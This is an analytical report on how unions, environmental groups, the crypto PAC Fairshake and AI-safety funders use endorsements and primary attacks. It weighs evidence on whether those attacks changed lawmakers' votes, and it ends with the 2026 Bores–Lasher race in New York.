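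The older groups have more to lose by taking such risks. According to the Sierra Club's guidelines, its lobbying often depends on moderate incumbents, who might stop helping if the club endorsed their opponents. Sunrise's strength is its young volunteers, so losing access probably hurts it less. The two approaches could help each other, as they might among gun groups, if Sunrise threatened incumbents and LCV protected those who did more for the climate. But the threat gives incumbents a reason to do more on climate only if doing so would end the threat. DeGette already had a strong climate score and climate bills to her name, and Sunrise opposed her over other issues.

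## How do labor unions decide, and what happens when they lose?

A labor federation endorses candidates on behalf of unions that may disagree. Most large American unions belong to the AFL-CIO, which has a national body and state and local branches. If a branch endorses a candidate whom many of its unions oppose, those unions can ignore the endorsement or campaign against the candidate. So the AFL-CIO, like the Sierra Club, requires much more than a bare majority to endorse.

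### Why a two-thirds rule often ends in neutrality

Under AFL-CIO (2026) rules, a state federation needs two-thirds of the votes cast to support or oppose a candidate. Otherwise it "shall be neutral." Before acting on a seat in the state legislature or the US House, it has to consider what its local branches recommend. If even the best candidate has a poor record, it may make a "limited endorsement," which states a preference but limits the help it gives. Only the national AFL-CIO may endorse a candidate for president, also by two-thirds. Canceling an endorsement takes a simple majority, so a candidate who barely got one keeps it unless about a quarter of the yes votes switch.

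When an endorsement requires two-thirds of the votes, any group of unions with just over a third can block it. Rhode Island's federation decides by a committee of 15. If all 15 vote, ten votes are enough to endorse and six can block. Unions often move in blocs, so members may not decide independently.

| Chance that each member prefers the more popular candidate | Chance that the committee endorses nobody |
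| --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

A simple-majority rule would produce an endorsement every time, including in the first row, where the choice is close to random. The two-thirds rule mostly keeps the federation out of races where its unions like both candidates.

It also keeps the federation out of some races in which most of them prefer the same candidate. In 2025 more than half of a Philadelphia AFL-CIO committee wanted to back the district attorney, Larry Krasner, for re-election, according to two anonymous sources in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly labor unions are split* (2025). But the building trades, which hold a significant share of the votes, mostly preferred Patrick Dugan, so the council, which had endorsed Krasner four years earlier, endorsed nobody.

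Rhode Island's governor, Dan McKee, also lost the support of a federation that had backed him before. In June 2026 he signed a union-backed ban on new charter schools, which his challenger, Helena Foulkes, said she would have vetoed. A month later the federation stayed neutral, and its president could not recall the last time it had declined to endorse a sitting Democratic governor, according to News From The States' *Influential AFL-CIO opts not to endorse in RI Democratic gubernatorial race* (2026). McKee was about 20 points behind in the polls, which may partly explain the decision. A federation that needs a two-thirds vote for each endorsement can't promise protection as firmly as the National Rifle Association does with its incumbent rule, because a politician who takes a risk for labor can't be sure how 15 union leaders will vote.

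Unions can endorse whomever they like even when their federation stays neutral. After the Philadelphia vote, the Teamsters and transit workers campaigned for Dugan, while the hotel workers and the largest municipal unions supported Krasner. When unions split this way, as when environmental groups do, labor has allies close to whoever wins, but voters learn less from labor's endorsements.

Neutrality also affects the race, and it tends to help the candidate who least needs the endorsement. The Illinois AFL-CIO stayed neutral in the state's 2026 Democratic primary for the US Senate and in nearly all the contested House primaries, though it endorsed Daniel Biss in the 9th district. Miller (2025), in *Illinois AFL-CIO won’t endorse in contested Democratic US Senate*, thought this probably helped Raja Krishnamoorthi, because it denied an important endorsement to rivals who had less money.

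Some federations avoid staying neutral by endorsing several candidates. In March 2026, California's federation backed four Democrats for governor because no shorter list could win two-thirds support, according to KPBS's *California’s powerful labor forces are divided* (2026). Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, called the endorsement "worthless."

### The campaign against Blanche Lincoln

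In 2010 unions campaigned against a sitting Democratic senator, Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas. They had counted on her to cast the 60th vote needed to defeat a Republican filibuster of the Employee Free Choice Act, a bill to make it easier to form unions, but she came out against the bill. She also opposed a government insurance plan in the health care bill and a labor lawyer's nomination to the National Labor Relations Board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Election loss actually was a win, unions say* (2010). She did vote for the health care law itself.

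Bill Halter, the lieutenant governor, announced his challenge on March 1, after a progressive group recruited him (Democracy Now!'s *Arkansas Sen. Lincoln to Face Challenge from Fellow Democrat* (2010)). The AFL-CIO soon voted to back him, and three of its unions pledged $3 million. Unions spent about $10 million in total.

Arkansas ranked 49th among the states in the share of workers in unions, so most of this campaign had to target nonmembers. The communications workers' union, CWA, counted more than 17,000 contacts with its own members. The AFL-CIO's Working America talked to about 90,000 people and mailed 1.75 million pieces for Halter, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Truthdig's *Unions Punish Lincoln in Arkansas*. One ad against Lincoln falsely said she had taken millions from oil companies and millions from banks. She had received well under $1 million from each industry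 in 18 years.

On May 18 neither candidate won a majority, which forced a runoff three weeks later. The public employees' union, AFSCME, then largely left the state, while Lincoln rallied support, including from former President Bill Clinton. AFSCME's president, Gerald McEntee, admitted in Roll Call's *Lincoln’s Victory Tests the State of the Unions* (2010) that leaving had been an error. A former Lincoln aide told the paper that she had also gained by attacking the unions as outsiders with money. She won 52% to 48%, so Halter would have tied if about one voter in 50 had switched to him.

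That night an unnamed White House official told Politico that labor had "flushed $10 million of their members' money down the toilet." The next day the press secretary, Robert Gibbs, declined to endorse that wording but said the money might have been more useful in close races that fall, according to Fox News' *White House questions union priorities as labor defends millions spent*. An AFL-CIO spokesman, Eddie Vale, told the Huffington Post (2010) that the federation was not an arm of the White House or any party.

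Gibbs' criticism was reasonable, but it probably overstated what the money could have done. The experiments described earlier found that campaign contact persuades almost nobody in a general election, and Republicans gained 63 House seats that November, far more than $10 million could have prevented. The unions' bigger problem was that they had little to gain from replacing Lincoln. She already faced an uphill race against the Republican John Boozman, who went on to beat her easily, and Halter would have had to win the same election. The unions also had little access to lose, because Lincoln opposed their main bill. So the case for spending $10 million rested almost entirely on its effect on other politicians.

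Union leaders made that case. Richard Trumka, the AFL-CIO's president, asked what unions could do in other states if they could come this close in Arkansas. Jon Youngdahl, political director of the service employees' union, named four House Democrats who had voted against the health care law and might be next: Larry Kissell, Zack Space, Mike McMahon and Michael Arcuri. John Michael Gonzalez, a strategist for centrist Democrats, instead called the campaign a "$10 million temper tantrum" that showed how weak unions were in conservative states.

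There is little evidence that other Democrats changed their votes. Three of the four on Youngdahl's list lost to Republicans that November, and only Kissell was reelected. The Employee Free Choice Act never became law. With Republicans controlling the House, other Democrats had few chances to cast the votes the unions wanted, so the threat was never fairly tested.

Halter's challenge may have changed Lincoln's own behavior. In April, six weeks after he entered, she proposed surprisingly tough rules for financial derivatives, including one that would have made big banks spin off their derivatives desks. Mother Jones' *A Runoff for Lincoln* (2010) reports a theory that she was trying to head off the charge that she was too close to Wall Street. The theory is unproven, but it fits the pattern of senators who moved toward their critics before a primary. Lincoln did not move on union law, though,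 so even if the theory is right, the unions' money won a concession on somebody else's issue.

Unions also lost in Pennsylvania on the day of the first round in Arkansas, this time by backing an incumbent instead of opposing one. Representative Joe Sestak beat Senator Arlen Specter, who had recently switched parties. The AFL-CIO had supported Sestak in his House races but endorsed Specter in the primary, and its deputy political director cited the federation's long history with Specter.

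### The teachers and Hillary Clinton

On July 11, 2015, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) endorsed Hillary Clinton for president, about seven months before anyone voted. No other national union had endorsed a candidate yet. In 2007 the AFT had waited until October. Its 45-member executive council made the decision, with three votes against. The AFT reported on its website that, in a survey, members who vote in Democratic primaries preferred Clinton to her nearest rival by more than three to one.

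Many supporters of Bernie Sanders were furious about the endorsement. Some complained that a poll of 1,150 likely Democratic voters couldn't represent the union, as People's World's *American Federation of Teachers endorses Hillary Clinton* reported. New Politics' *AFT's endorsement of Clinton* objected that the union hadn't released its interviews with the candidates, and demanded a referendum. Others pointed out that the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, sat on the board of a pro-Clinton super PAC.

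The complaint about the poll is weak, since a random sample of 1,150 is accurate to about three percentage points. The objection to the timing is much stronger. Sanders was still rising in the polls, and Barbara Bowen, one of the three dissenters, argued in Clarion's *AFT’s Clinton Endorsement Controversy* (2015) that the endorsement signaled to Clinton that she didn't have to move toward the union's positions. Two weeks after the endorsement, Clinton was still vague about a Pacific trade deal when she met with the AFL-CIO's political committee, though the federation opposed the deal and Sanders and Martin O'Malley clearly rejected it. She came out against it that October, so the endorsement hadn't removed all the pressure on her, perhaps because Sanders was still running.

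Some members threatened to quit or to stop giving to the union's political fund. Joshua Pechthalt, another dissenter, urged them not to, partly because conservative groups were already going to court to cut off public-sector unions' money. Those groups succeeded in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that public employees who don't join a union can't be made to pay it fees, which made the threat to leave more serious.

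The AFL-CIO itself waited until June 16, 2016 to endorse Clinton, who was already the presumptive nominee (Thomas (2016), in *Clinton wins endorsement of the AFL-CIO*). The endorsement came too late to affect the primary, but by then the federation also had much less to quarrel about.

The AFT changed how it consulted members for its 2020 endorsement but left the decision with its leaders. *Teachers Want More of a Say in Their Unions' Political Endorsements* (Will, 2018) reports that convention delegates unanimously resolved in 2018 that endorsed candidates should support priorities such as universal health care and free public college. AFT's *2020 Presidential Endorsement Process* promised forums and polls, and encouraged local unions to work for their preferred candidates before the national union chose one. In February 2020 the council urged members to help Joe Biden, Sanders or Elizabeth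 Warren. In late March it endorsed only Biden. By then he led in delegates, and a new survey of 1,207 members found him ahead of Sanders, 60% to 30%.

The new process reduced the union's influence, because endorsing the front-runner in a two-person race rarely changes the result. It also drew criticism from a retired professor, who said in *Endorsements Still Touchy for Teachers’ Unions in Presidential Election Season* (Will, 2020) that the union had plainly been pushing Warren or Biden while claiming to support all three.

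Few unions let members decide directly. One exception is the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which held an electronic vote among about 19,000 Californians before endorsing Katie Porter for governor (NUHW, *Statewide vote by key California union delivers gubernatorial endorsement to Katie Porter*, 2025).

### What members add, and what they cost

A union endorsement comes with campaign help. The Illinois federation offers its candidates volunteers who reach 1.7 million people in union households in person, by phone and by text. Politicians know that these people will vote again, which makes it easier for a union to recover from a loss.

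Unions can reconcile quickly with a candidate they opposed. In New York's 2025 mayoral primary, the hotel workers' union and 32BJ SEIU, which represents building workers, endorsed Andrew Cuomo, who lost to Zohran Mamdani. About a week later, both unions rallied with Mamdani in the building where they had hosted Cuomo a couple of weeks before, according to PoliticsNY's *NYC Mayor's Race* (2025). Mamdani still had to win in November, so their support was useful to him. The winner of a primary in a safe seat needs that support much less, so a union that backed the loser there should expect a slower reconciliation.

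New Jersey's largest teachers' union spent about $45 million backing its president, Sean Spiller, in the 2025 primary for governor. He finished fifth, and the union spent more than $500 for each vote he received (Fox 2025, *NJEA spent more than $500 for every vote Sean Spiller received*). The winner, Mikie Sherrill, accepted the union's endorsement three months later.

The union had more trouble with its own members. A 125-member committee had endorsed Spiller, and teachers had little say in the spending. Two teachers sued over the use of their dues, with help from a law firm that opposes public-sector unions. The union calls the suit baseless. When Spiller ran for president of the national teachers' union in 2026, his state union endorsed nobody, and he lost (New Jersey Globe, *Sean Spiller falls short in bid to lead national teachers union*, 2026). Such conflicts may become more common,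 since union members are growing more politically diverse, according to *Union organizing, midterms take center stage at AFL-CIO convention in Minneapolis* (Gonyea, 2026).

A group with donors and few members faces neither the two-thirds vote nor the member revolt. When a handful of donors supply most of the money, as at Leading the Future, they can approve a strategy in an afternoon, which makes it easy to choose between two friendly candidates. But the people deciding don't have to work with the rival's supporters afterward, so the group can miss the warning a union gets when its committee is divided. Losing a few large donors would hurt more than angering a few thousand members, though donors are less likely to object to a choice they helped make.

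The donor-funded group also has less to offer a winner it opposed, because it can't deliver a bloc of voters. It can promise to advertise for the winner next time, which matters little in a safe seat, or to stay out of the race, which is closer to a threat. It should therefore probably expect to lose more access than a union would after the same campaign.

Members can also give unions power over AI policy. In February 2026, union leaders from Nevada and other states with early presidential primaries told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support limits on AI in the workplace if he wanted their help in 2028 (Bloomberg Law, *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI*, 2026). They could do this before Newsom had entered the race and without buying an ad. An AI safety group with no members in Nevada would need another way to influence a presidential candidate.

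## What did the crypto industry get from attacking candidates in primaries?

The crypto industry has no union members to canvass for it, so it tries to influence politicians mostly with money. It needed that influence after FTX, a large crypto exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says the collapse left crypto "politically radioactive." Yet in July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set the federal rules the industry wanted for stablecoins, digital coins meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In between, the industry spent about $140 million on the 2024 campaigns (Roll Call, 2025). Some of that money paid for attacks on Democrats in their own primaries, and the crypto super PAC Fairshake owes its fearsome reputation largely to those attacks.

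### How Fairshake works

Fairshake is a network of three super PACs. Defend American Jobs supports Republicans, Protect Progress supports Democrats, and the third, also called Fairshake, paid for the best-known attacks. Most of the money comes from Coinbase, a crypto exchange, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). In the 2026 cycle, Defend American Jobs spent $105.0 million, Protect Progress spent $30.3 million and the Fairshake super PAC spent $19.4 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026).

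The network raises money long before it needs it. It reported $193 million on hand at the beginning of 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. Its largest primary attack that year cost about $10 million, so it had enough for about 19 attacks of that size, but far more than 19 politicians could worry about being attacked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator gains 1 point from voting for tougher crypto rules and would lose 10 if Fairshake attacked. The vote is worth casting only if the chance of an attack is below 10%. If 40 legislators openly oppose the industry and Fairshake can afford 19 attacks, each has an almost 50% chance of being attacked and should give in. If 200 oppose it, the chance falls to 9.5% and each can vote for the rules. So the threat works best on an issue that few politicians care to fight about, and it weakens when a party votes together.

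Fairshake's ads rarely mention crypto. When it attacked Representative Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, it accused her of taking "campaign cash from the big banks, big pharma, and big oil" (CoinDesk, *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter*, 2024). Its message to politicians was blunter. A person familiar with the network told Duhigg, in *Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster* (2024), that Fairshake helps politicians who support crypto and will "tear you apart" if you oppose it.

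Politicians can also look up their grades on crypto from Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit Coinbase launched in 2023. By June 2024 it had almost a million members, who had emailed or called Congress more than 200,000 times, according to Fortune (2024). For 2026 it planned to grade incumbents mainly on their votes on the GENIUS Act and on the Clarity Act, a broader bill to divide oversight of crypto between two federal agencies. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for a nonprofit tied to Fairshake who also helps run Leading the Future, called Clarity "the most important vote members will take this Congress."

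### How hostile was Katie Porter?

Fairshake spent about $10 million against Porter, roughly 80 times what the super PAC itself had spent on either of the two current candidates it had helped most by June 2024. It had spent only about $122,000 on each, although both had been crucial in drafting a major crypto bill, Fortune reported.

Porter had said very little about crypto. She strongly favored financial regulation but "hadn't taken any real position on the industry," writes Mueller (2025) in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*. Fairshake reportedly saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of crypto's leading critics. That was a reasonable guess about what Porter would do rather than a response to anything she had done. Chris Larsen, a former chief executive of the crypto company Ripple, has since backed her, so at least one prominent person in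 the industry didn't regard her as an enemy.

Attacking a candidate without a record of hostility to crypto may frighten other politicians, but it doesn't show them how to avoid being attacked. A legislator who stays silent on crypto, as Porter had, can't conclude that silence is safe. Stand With Crypto introduced its standard survey in 2024, amid confusion over how the industry chose its targets. The group's grades gave politicians a clearer way to avoid attacks.

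The ads probably didn't decide the race either. Porter finished a distant third, behind a Republican and her fellow Democrat Adam Schiff. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, also gave $5 million to the super PAC supporting Schiff.

Fairshake's next two well-known targets were Representatives Jamaal Bowman of New York and Cori Bush of Missouri, whom AIPAC's super PAC was already trying to defeat. The AIPAC group started a month before Fairshake in Bowman's race and spent $9.87 million to Fairshake's $2.08 million. In Bush's race it started almost two months earlier and spent $5.24 million to Fairshake's $1.41 million. Both members lost. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that Fairshake entered such races "largely to get the headline, because they knew it might be a sure thing." Fairshake's spokesman called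 the account "all BS."

Mueller also found that AIPAC had been involved in 61 of the 65 races where Fairshake spent money in 2024. That overlap is weaker evidence against Fairshake than it looks, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates, enough for about three-quarters of the seats up for election. The timing in the Bowman and Bush races is better evidence. A group that joins a campaign its target is already losing can claim credit for the defeat while spending little, and other politicians may not look closely at who contributed most to it.

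### Illinois in 2026

Illinois had several open seats in March 2026, and the industry chose sides in five Democratic primaries. In the biggest, for the Senate, Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton. Her main rival, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, had voted for crypto legislation in the House.

Stratton won. Governor JB Pritzker had endorsed her within a day of her entering the race and gave at least $5 million to a super PAC supporting her, according to DL News' *Crypto loses Illinois Senate vote*. Stratton and her allies also made the attack a campaign issue, accusing Fairshake of trying to "buy" the seat. Warren campaigned for her, and Illinois Senator Tammy Duckworth publicly worried about sending someone "deeply compromised" to the Senate.

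State Representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported state laws to regulate both crypto and AI, also won his primary for an open House seat. Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, and at least four other groups either opposed him or helped his rivals, according to Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026).

Crypto super PACs spent $14.2 million in the Illinois primaries. White calculated in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective* that the $12.8 million spent on the Stratton and Ford races failed to achieve its aim. The industry got the result it wanted in the other three races, but probably would have without spending anything. Robert Peters, a state legislator it attacked, had been polling third and got 12% of the vote. It supported Melissa Bean, who led in the polls, and Nikki Budzinski,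 a sitting member of Congress.

Fairshake's spokesman still said that night that Illinois voters had "elected more pro-crypto members of Congress." The network could easily afford the losses, since $14.2 million was less than 6% of what crypto super PACs had left. But politicians elsewhere had seen two candidates survive an attack.

### Al Green, Christian Menefee and a new map

The industry's best result in a primary came in Houston that May. Representative Al Green, who had served in Congress since 2005, sat on the House committee that handles crypto and had voted against both the GENIUS and Clarity Acts. Stand With Crypto gave him an F and his opponent, Representative Christian Menefee, an A. Protect Progress spent more than $5 million supporting Menefee. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ads never mentioned crypto and focused on the candidates' ages, which were 78 for Green and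 38 for Menefee.

Menefee beat Green in the primary runoff. A Fairshake spokesman called the group "the difference-maker in this race" and said the result proved that hostility to crypto "carries real electoral consequences" (Brown, 2026, *Rep. Christian Menefee defeats Rep. Al Green in primary runoff*).

Green and Menefee, both sitting Democrats, ran against each other because of redistricting. Texas Republicans redrew the state's map in 2025 and moved Green from the 9th district into a new 18th, which included parts of both men's districts. Menefee had won a special election in the old 18th only in January 2026. One of them had to lose, so incumbency couldn't protect Green as it normally would, but the new map didn't determine which of them would win.

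The vote totals make Fairshake's claim doubtful. Menefee led the first round in March by about 46% to 44%, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Christian Menefee Defeats Longtime Rep. Al Green In High Profile Texas Runoff*, and won the runoff with 71%, according to Defender Network. Even if every first-round voter who backed neither him nor Green had moved to him, he would have reached only 56%. The rest of his gain must have come from new voters, or from Green's supporters switching or staying home. Ads that persuaded 5% of voters, roughly the top of the range given earlier for primaries, would have moved the margin by 10 points, and Menefee won by 42.

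Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, thought the money "really tilted the balance." He also said voters liked both men and chose the younger one. Renée Cross of the University of Houston likewise saw a generational difference, and her polls showed favorable views of both candidates. The ads may well have made the age gap more prominent, but it existed without them.

| Target | Crypto money | Result | What else affected the race |
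| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katie Porter, California, 2024 | About $10 million | Lost | A strong rival with his own outside support |
| Jamaal Bowman, New York, 2024 | $2.1 million | Lost | $9.9 million from AIPAC's super PAC |
| Cori Bush, Missouri, 2024 | $1.4 million | Lost | $5.2 million from AIPAC's super PAC |
| Juliana Stratton, Illinois, 2026 | $10.3 million | Won | The governor's endorsement and money |
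| La Shawn Ford, Illinois, 2026 | $2.5 million | Won | At least four other groups on the other side |
| Robert Peters, Illinois, 2026 | More than $800,000 | Lost | Already third in the polls |
| Al Green, Texas, 2026 | More than $5 million, for his opponent | Lost | Redistricting and age |
| Oliver Gilbert, Florida, 2026 | $2.1 million | Won | Unclear |

Five of these eight targets lost, and all five had another serious problem. The attacks may still have contributed to their losses, especially by discouraging donors or volunteers, but Fairshake did not clearly end an otherwise secure career in any of these races.

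Its overall results in 2026 were similar. Fairshake claimed wins in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the network won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Primaries went better than the general election. Of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners.

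### Did members of Congress change their votes?

If the attacks frightened politicians, crypto bills should have gained Democratic votes after 2024. Republican support had little room to grow, since 208 of 217 House Republicans had already voted for the industry's main bill in May 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *House passes FIT21 crypto bill with majority bipartisan support*.

| Vote | Date | Democrats in favor | Outcome |
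| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal of an accounting rule for crypto, Senate | May 2024 | 11 | Passed, then vetoed by Biden |
| FIT21, House | May 2024 | 71 | Passed |
| GENIUS Act, Senate | June 2025 | 18 | Passed |
| GENIUS Act, House | July 2025 | 102 | Passed |
| Clarity Act, House | July 2025 | 78 | Passed |
| Clarity Act, Senate | September 2026 | 0 | Blocked |

The fairest comparison in the House is between FIT21 and the Clarity Act, because both would have moved much of the oversight of crypto from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to a smaller agency. Democratic support rose by only seven votes, from 71 to 78, although Ferguson and colleagues note that 78 was more than double the number expected. GENIUS received 102 Democratic votes, but it was a narrower bill on stablecoins, and the House held no comparable vote in 2024.

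The comparison is imperfect because the House voted on FIT21 about 11 weeks after Porter lost, so some of the 71 may already have had her defeat in mind. However, the attacks on Bowman and Bush came after the vote. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, also lost later, after Fairshake's Republican arm spent $40 million supporting his opponent.

Some members did switch. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* lists Salud Carbajal and Lou Correa of California and Lois Frankel of Florida among those who voted against FIT21. All three voted for Clarity a year later, according to wtfvote.us' *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. Diehl is a harsh critic of the industry and gets a few names wrong, so the totals are more reliable than any one name.

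Even so, the two lists suggest that the industry gained more votes from elections than from changing members' minds. Of the first 26 Democrats in alphabetical order who voted for Clarity, 14 had voted for FIT21 and eight had joined the House since then. At most four had changed their minds. They are the three who switched and Jared Golden of Maine, who was in the House in 2024 but is missing from Diehl's list of FIT21 supporters.

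The Senate results are more mixed. Talking Points Memo's *Senate Passes Massive Cryptocurrency Bill, Ignoring Risk To Financial System* lists the 18 Democrats who voted for GENIUS. Five were new senators, and four of them, including Schiff, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, had voted for FIT21 as House members. Fairshake had spent about $20 million to help elect Gallego and Slotkin, so it was rewarding people who already agreed with it.

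Nine others were sitting senators who hadn't voted to repeal the accounting rule in 2024:

- Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada
- John Fetterman of Pennsylvania
- Kirsten Gillibrand of New York
- Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire
- Martin Heinrich of New Mexico
- Jon Ossoff of Georgia
- Alex Padilla of California
- Mark Warner of Virginia
- Raphael Warnock of Georgia

These nine senators are the most likely to have changed position, although the two measures were very different. Gillibrand was GENIUS's first Democratic cosponsor, so fear of the industry probably doesn't explain her vote. Four senators, Mark Kelly, Gary Peters, Chuck Schumer and Ron Wyden, moved the other way, voting for the repeal but not for GENIUS.

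Democrats also bargained over the GENIUS Act. In May 2025 they blocked the bill in a 48-to-49 procedural vote amid concern about the Trump family's crypto businesses, American Banker reported in *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. Warner voted no, then helped negotiate the version that passed.

The Clarity Act is the clearest evidence that the attacks did not create lasting fear among lawmakers. In May 2026 Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland voted for it in the Banking Committee, and others said they might support it on the floor with changes, according to Coin Insider's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Clarity Act 15-9 in Bipartisan Vote*. On September 15 the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).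 Neither Fairshake's help for Gallego and Slotkin nor its attacks on others won the industry any Democratic votes on the floor.

The threat of a primary attack was weak by then because the primaries were nearly over and a senator's next one could be as much as six years away. A senator who votes with the whole party is also not an obvious target.

### Other explanations for the industry's gains

The 2024 presidential election changed crypto policy more directly than any primary did. The SEC was aggressive toward the industry under Biden. Its approach changed radically under Trump, and its new chair, Paul Atkins, had been an adviser to the industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Trump also pressed Congress to pass GENIUS and Clarity. Crypto executives had courted him early in the campaign, so the industry can claim some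 credit for these changes, but not because of anything it did in Democratic primaries.

Biden's departure also let Democrats support crypto bills without defying a president of their own party. Ferguson and colleagues say that most House Democrats followed his administration in opposing such bills in 2024. The change of president alone could account for seven more votes a year later, although the Trump family's crypto profits gave Democrats a new reason to vote no.

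House Democratic leaders didn't push members firmly in either direction. According to Diehl's lists, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, the second- and third-ranking leaders, voted for FIT21, while the leader, Hakeem Jeffries, voted against it. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, pressed to amend Clarity to ban presidents from sponsoring cryptocurrencies. Because the leaders were divided, members could vote with the industry without defying the party.

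Ordinary contributions are another possibility. In Ferguson and colleagues' analysis of House Democrats' votes on the two bills, members who had received more money from crypto interests were more likely to vote for GENIUS. The odds rose by 0.2% for every $1,000, or about 22% for $100,000. More conservative members and those from richer districts were also more likely to vote yes. The industry gives to members who already support it, so the money may have followed their opinions. Ritchie Torres of New York, for instance, cosponsored Clarity and received $116,500, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*, but he was already helping to lead the House's crypto caucus.

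That analysis covers contributions to legislators, not attacks on their colleagues, so it can't show whether fear of being attacked influenced them. It does find that a member's margin of victory made no difference, but a member who wins every general election by 40 points can still fear losing a primary.

Adam Green, who co-founded a group that backs progressive Democrats, said the industry's 2024 spending had "a chilling effect" on political leaders. Green opposes the industry, and nobody can count the critical speeches and bills that politicians decided not to write. Fear would most likely lead to this kind of silence, because staying quiet hurts a legislator much less than casting an unpopular vote. But there is little evidence that the attacks changed votes, beyond a few switches that could have other causes.

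### What happened when the targets won

All three Democrats who survived the industry's attacks in the 2026 primaries also won in November. Stratton will be a senator, and Ford and Gilbert will be House members. Sherrod Brown will return to the Senate in the Ohio seat that JD Vance left, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Bernie Moreno, his 2024 opponent, still holds Ohio's other seat, so the industry keeps that gain from its spending.

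These members haven't yet voted on crypto in the new Congress, and there is no evidence that any of them has reconciled with the industry. Stratton's office didn't answer a question from DL News about her position. If she was undecided, an eight-figure campaign against her gave her a good reason to oppose the industry. Warren and Duckworth had also made resistance to crypto money part of their case for electing her, so voting with the industry would now be awkward for her.

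The network's effort to have friends in both parties also caused trouble with Republicans. In May 2026, Axios reported that they were "increasingly frustrated" that Fairshake had $165 million and hadn't said which races it would enter, although their party had advanced the industry's bills. The network went on to spend heavily for them. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), it spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats over the whole cycle. Democrats then won sweeping victories, and Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost.

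### What other groups could copy

Any large network can create an arm for each party, as both AI networks did. Published grades cost little and make a threat more useful. Groups can also copy the crypto industry's early support for allies in open seats, which was probably its best investment because several allies it helped elect in 2024 joined the committees that drafted the stablecoin law.

The attacks are harder to copy because they worked best when few people were paying attention. Menefee said he didn't think crypto was "the main concern at every person's doorstep." Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, said voters hadn't formed clear opinions of the crypto and AI industries because both were new to politics. Fairshake could therefore attack Porter over her donors without having to defend crypto. A group whose issue voters already know about could expect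 questions about its motives.

The industry's opponents were also unprepared in 2024. The attack caught Porter off guard, and Adam Green described crypto as "the only player on the block." Two years later, Stratton had a governor's money and could campaign against her attackers. Any group that copies the method now will face candidates who have seen it before.

Fairshake's 2026 attacks also give little guidance to a group choosing between two candidates who support it, because Fairshake mostly targeted politicians who had opposed the industry. Green had an F rating, and Ford and Peters had supported state regulation. If an issue group attacked a cosponsor of its own bill, that would be closer to what Fairshake did to Porter, but with less justification, because Porter had never signed on to anything the industry wanted.

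## What happened when AI safety groups backed one supporter of regulation against another in New York?

New York's 12th congressional district, in midtown and upper Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the primary on June 23, 2026 was almost certain to decide who would succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The two strongest candidates, Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, served together in the State Assembly, and both had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Groups that want tougher AI rules spent about $19 million to help Bores, but Lasher won.

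### The author and the cosponsor

The RAISE Act makes the largest AI companies report on how they guard against catastrophic risks, such as somebody using AI to engineer a virus. Bores, a computer engineer who had worked for the data company Palantir, was its lead sponsor. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Eric Neyman wrote that Bores made AI safety his first priority after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, and that he spent a huge amount of political capital getting the RAISE Act through the legislature. Neyman was asking for donations, so he had a reason to praise Bores, but Leading the Future's decision to single Bores out fits his account.

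Lasher was one of the bill's 34 cosponsors, which shows little beyond his support for it. But he also had his own record on AI. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* describes his bills to study AI's effect on jobs in the state, limit how banks use it in lending and employers use it in hiring, and protect health data. Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against them, mostly because he thought they were too broad. The article's author, who had hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, concedes that Bores's concern may have been legitimate.

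Lasher supported a moratorium on building data centers and Bores did not, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

| | Bores | Lasher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act | Lead sponsor | One of 34 cosponsors |
| Bills on AI in hiring, lending and health data | Often voted no | Wrote them |
| Data center moratorium | Did not support it | Supported it |

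Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way" (Newsday, 2026). If he meant it, his network saw only a modest difference between the two men, and its main reason for spending millions on one of them must have been something other than winning the seat.

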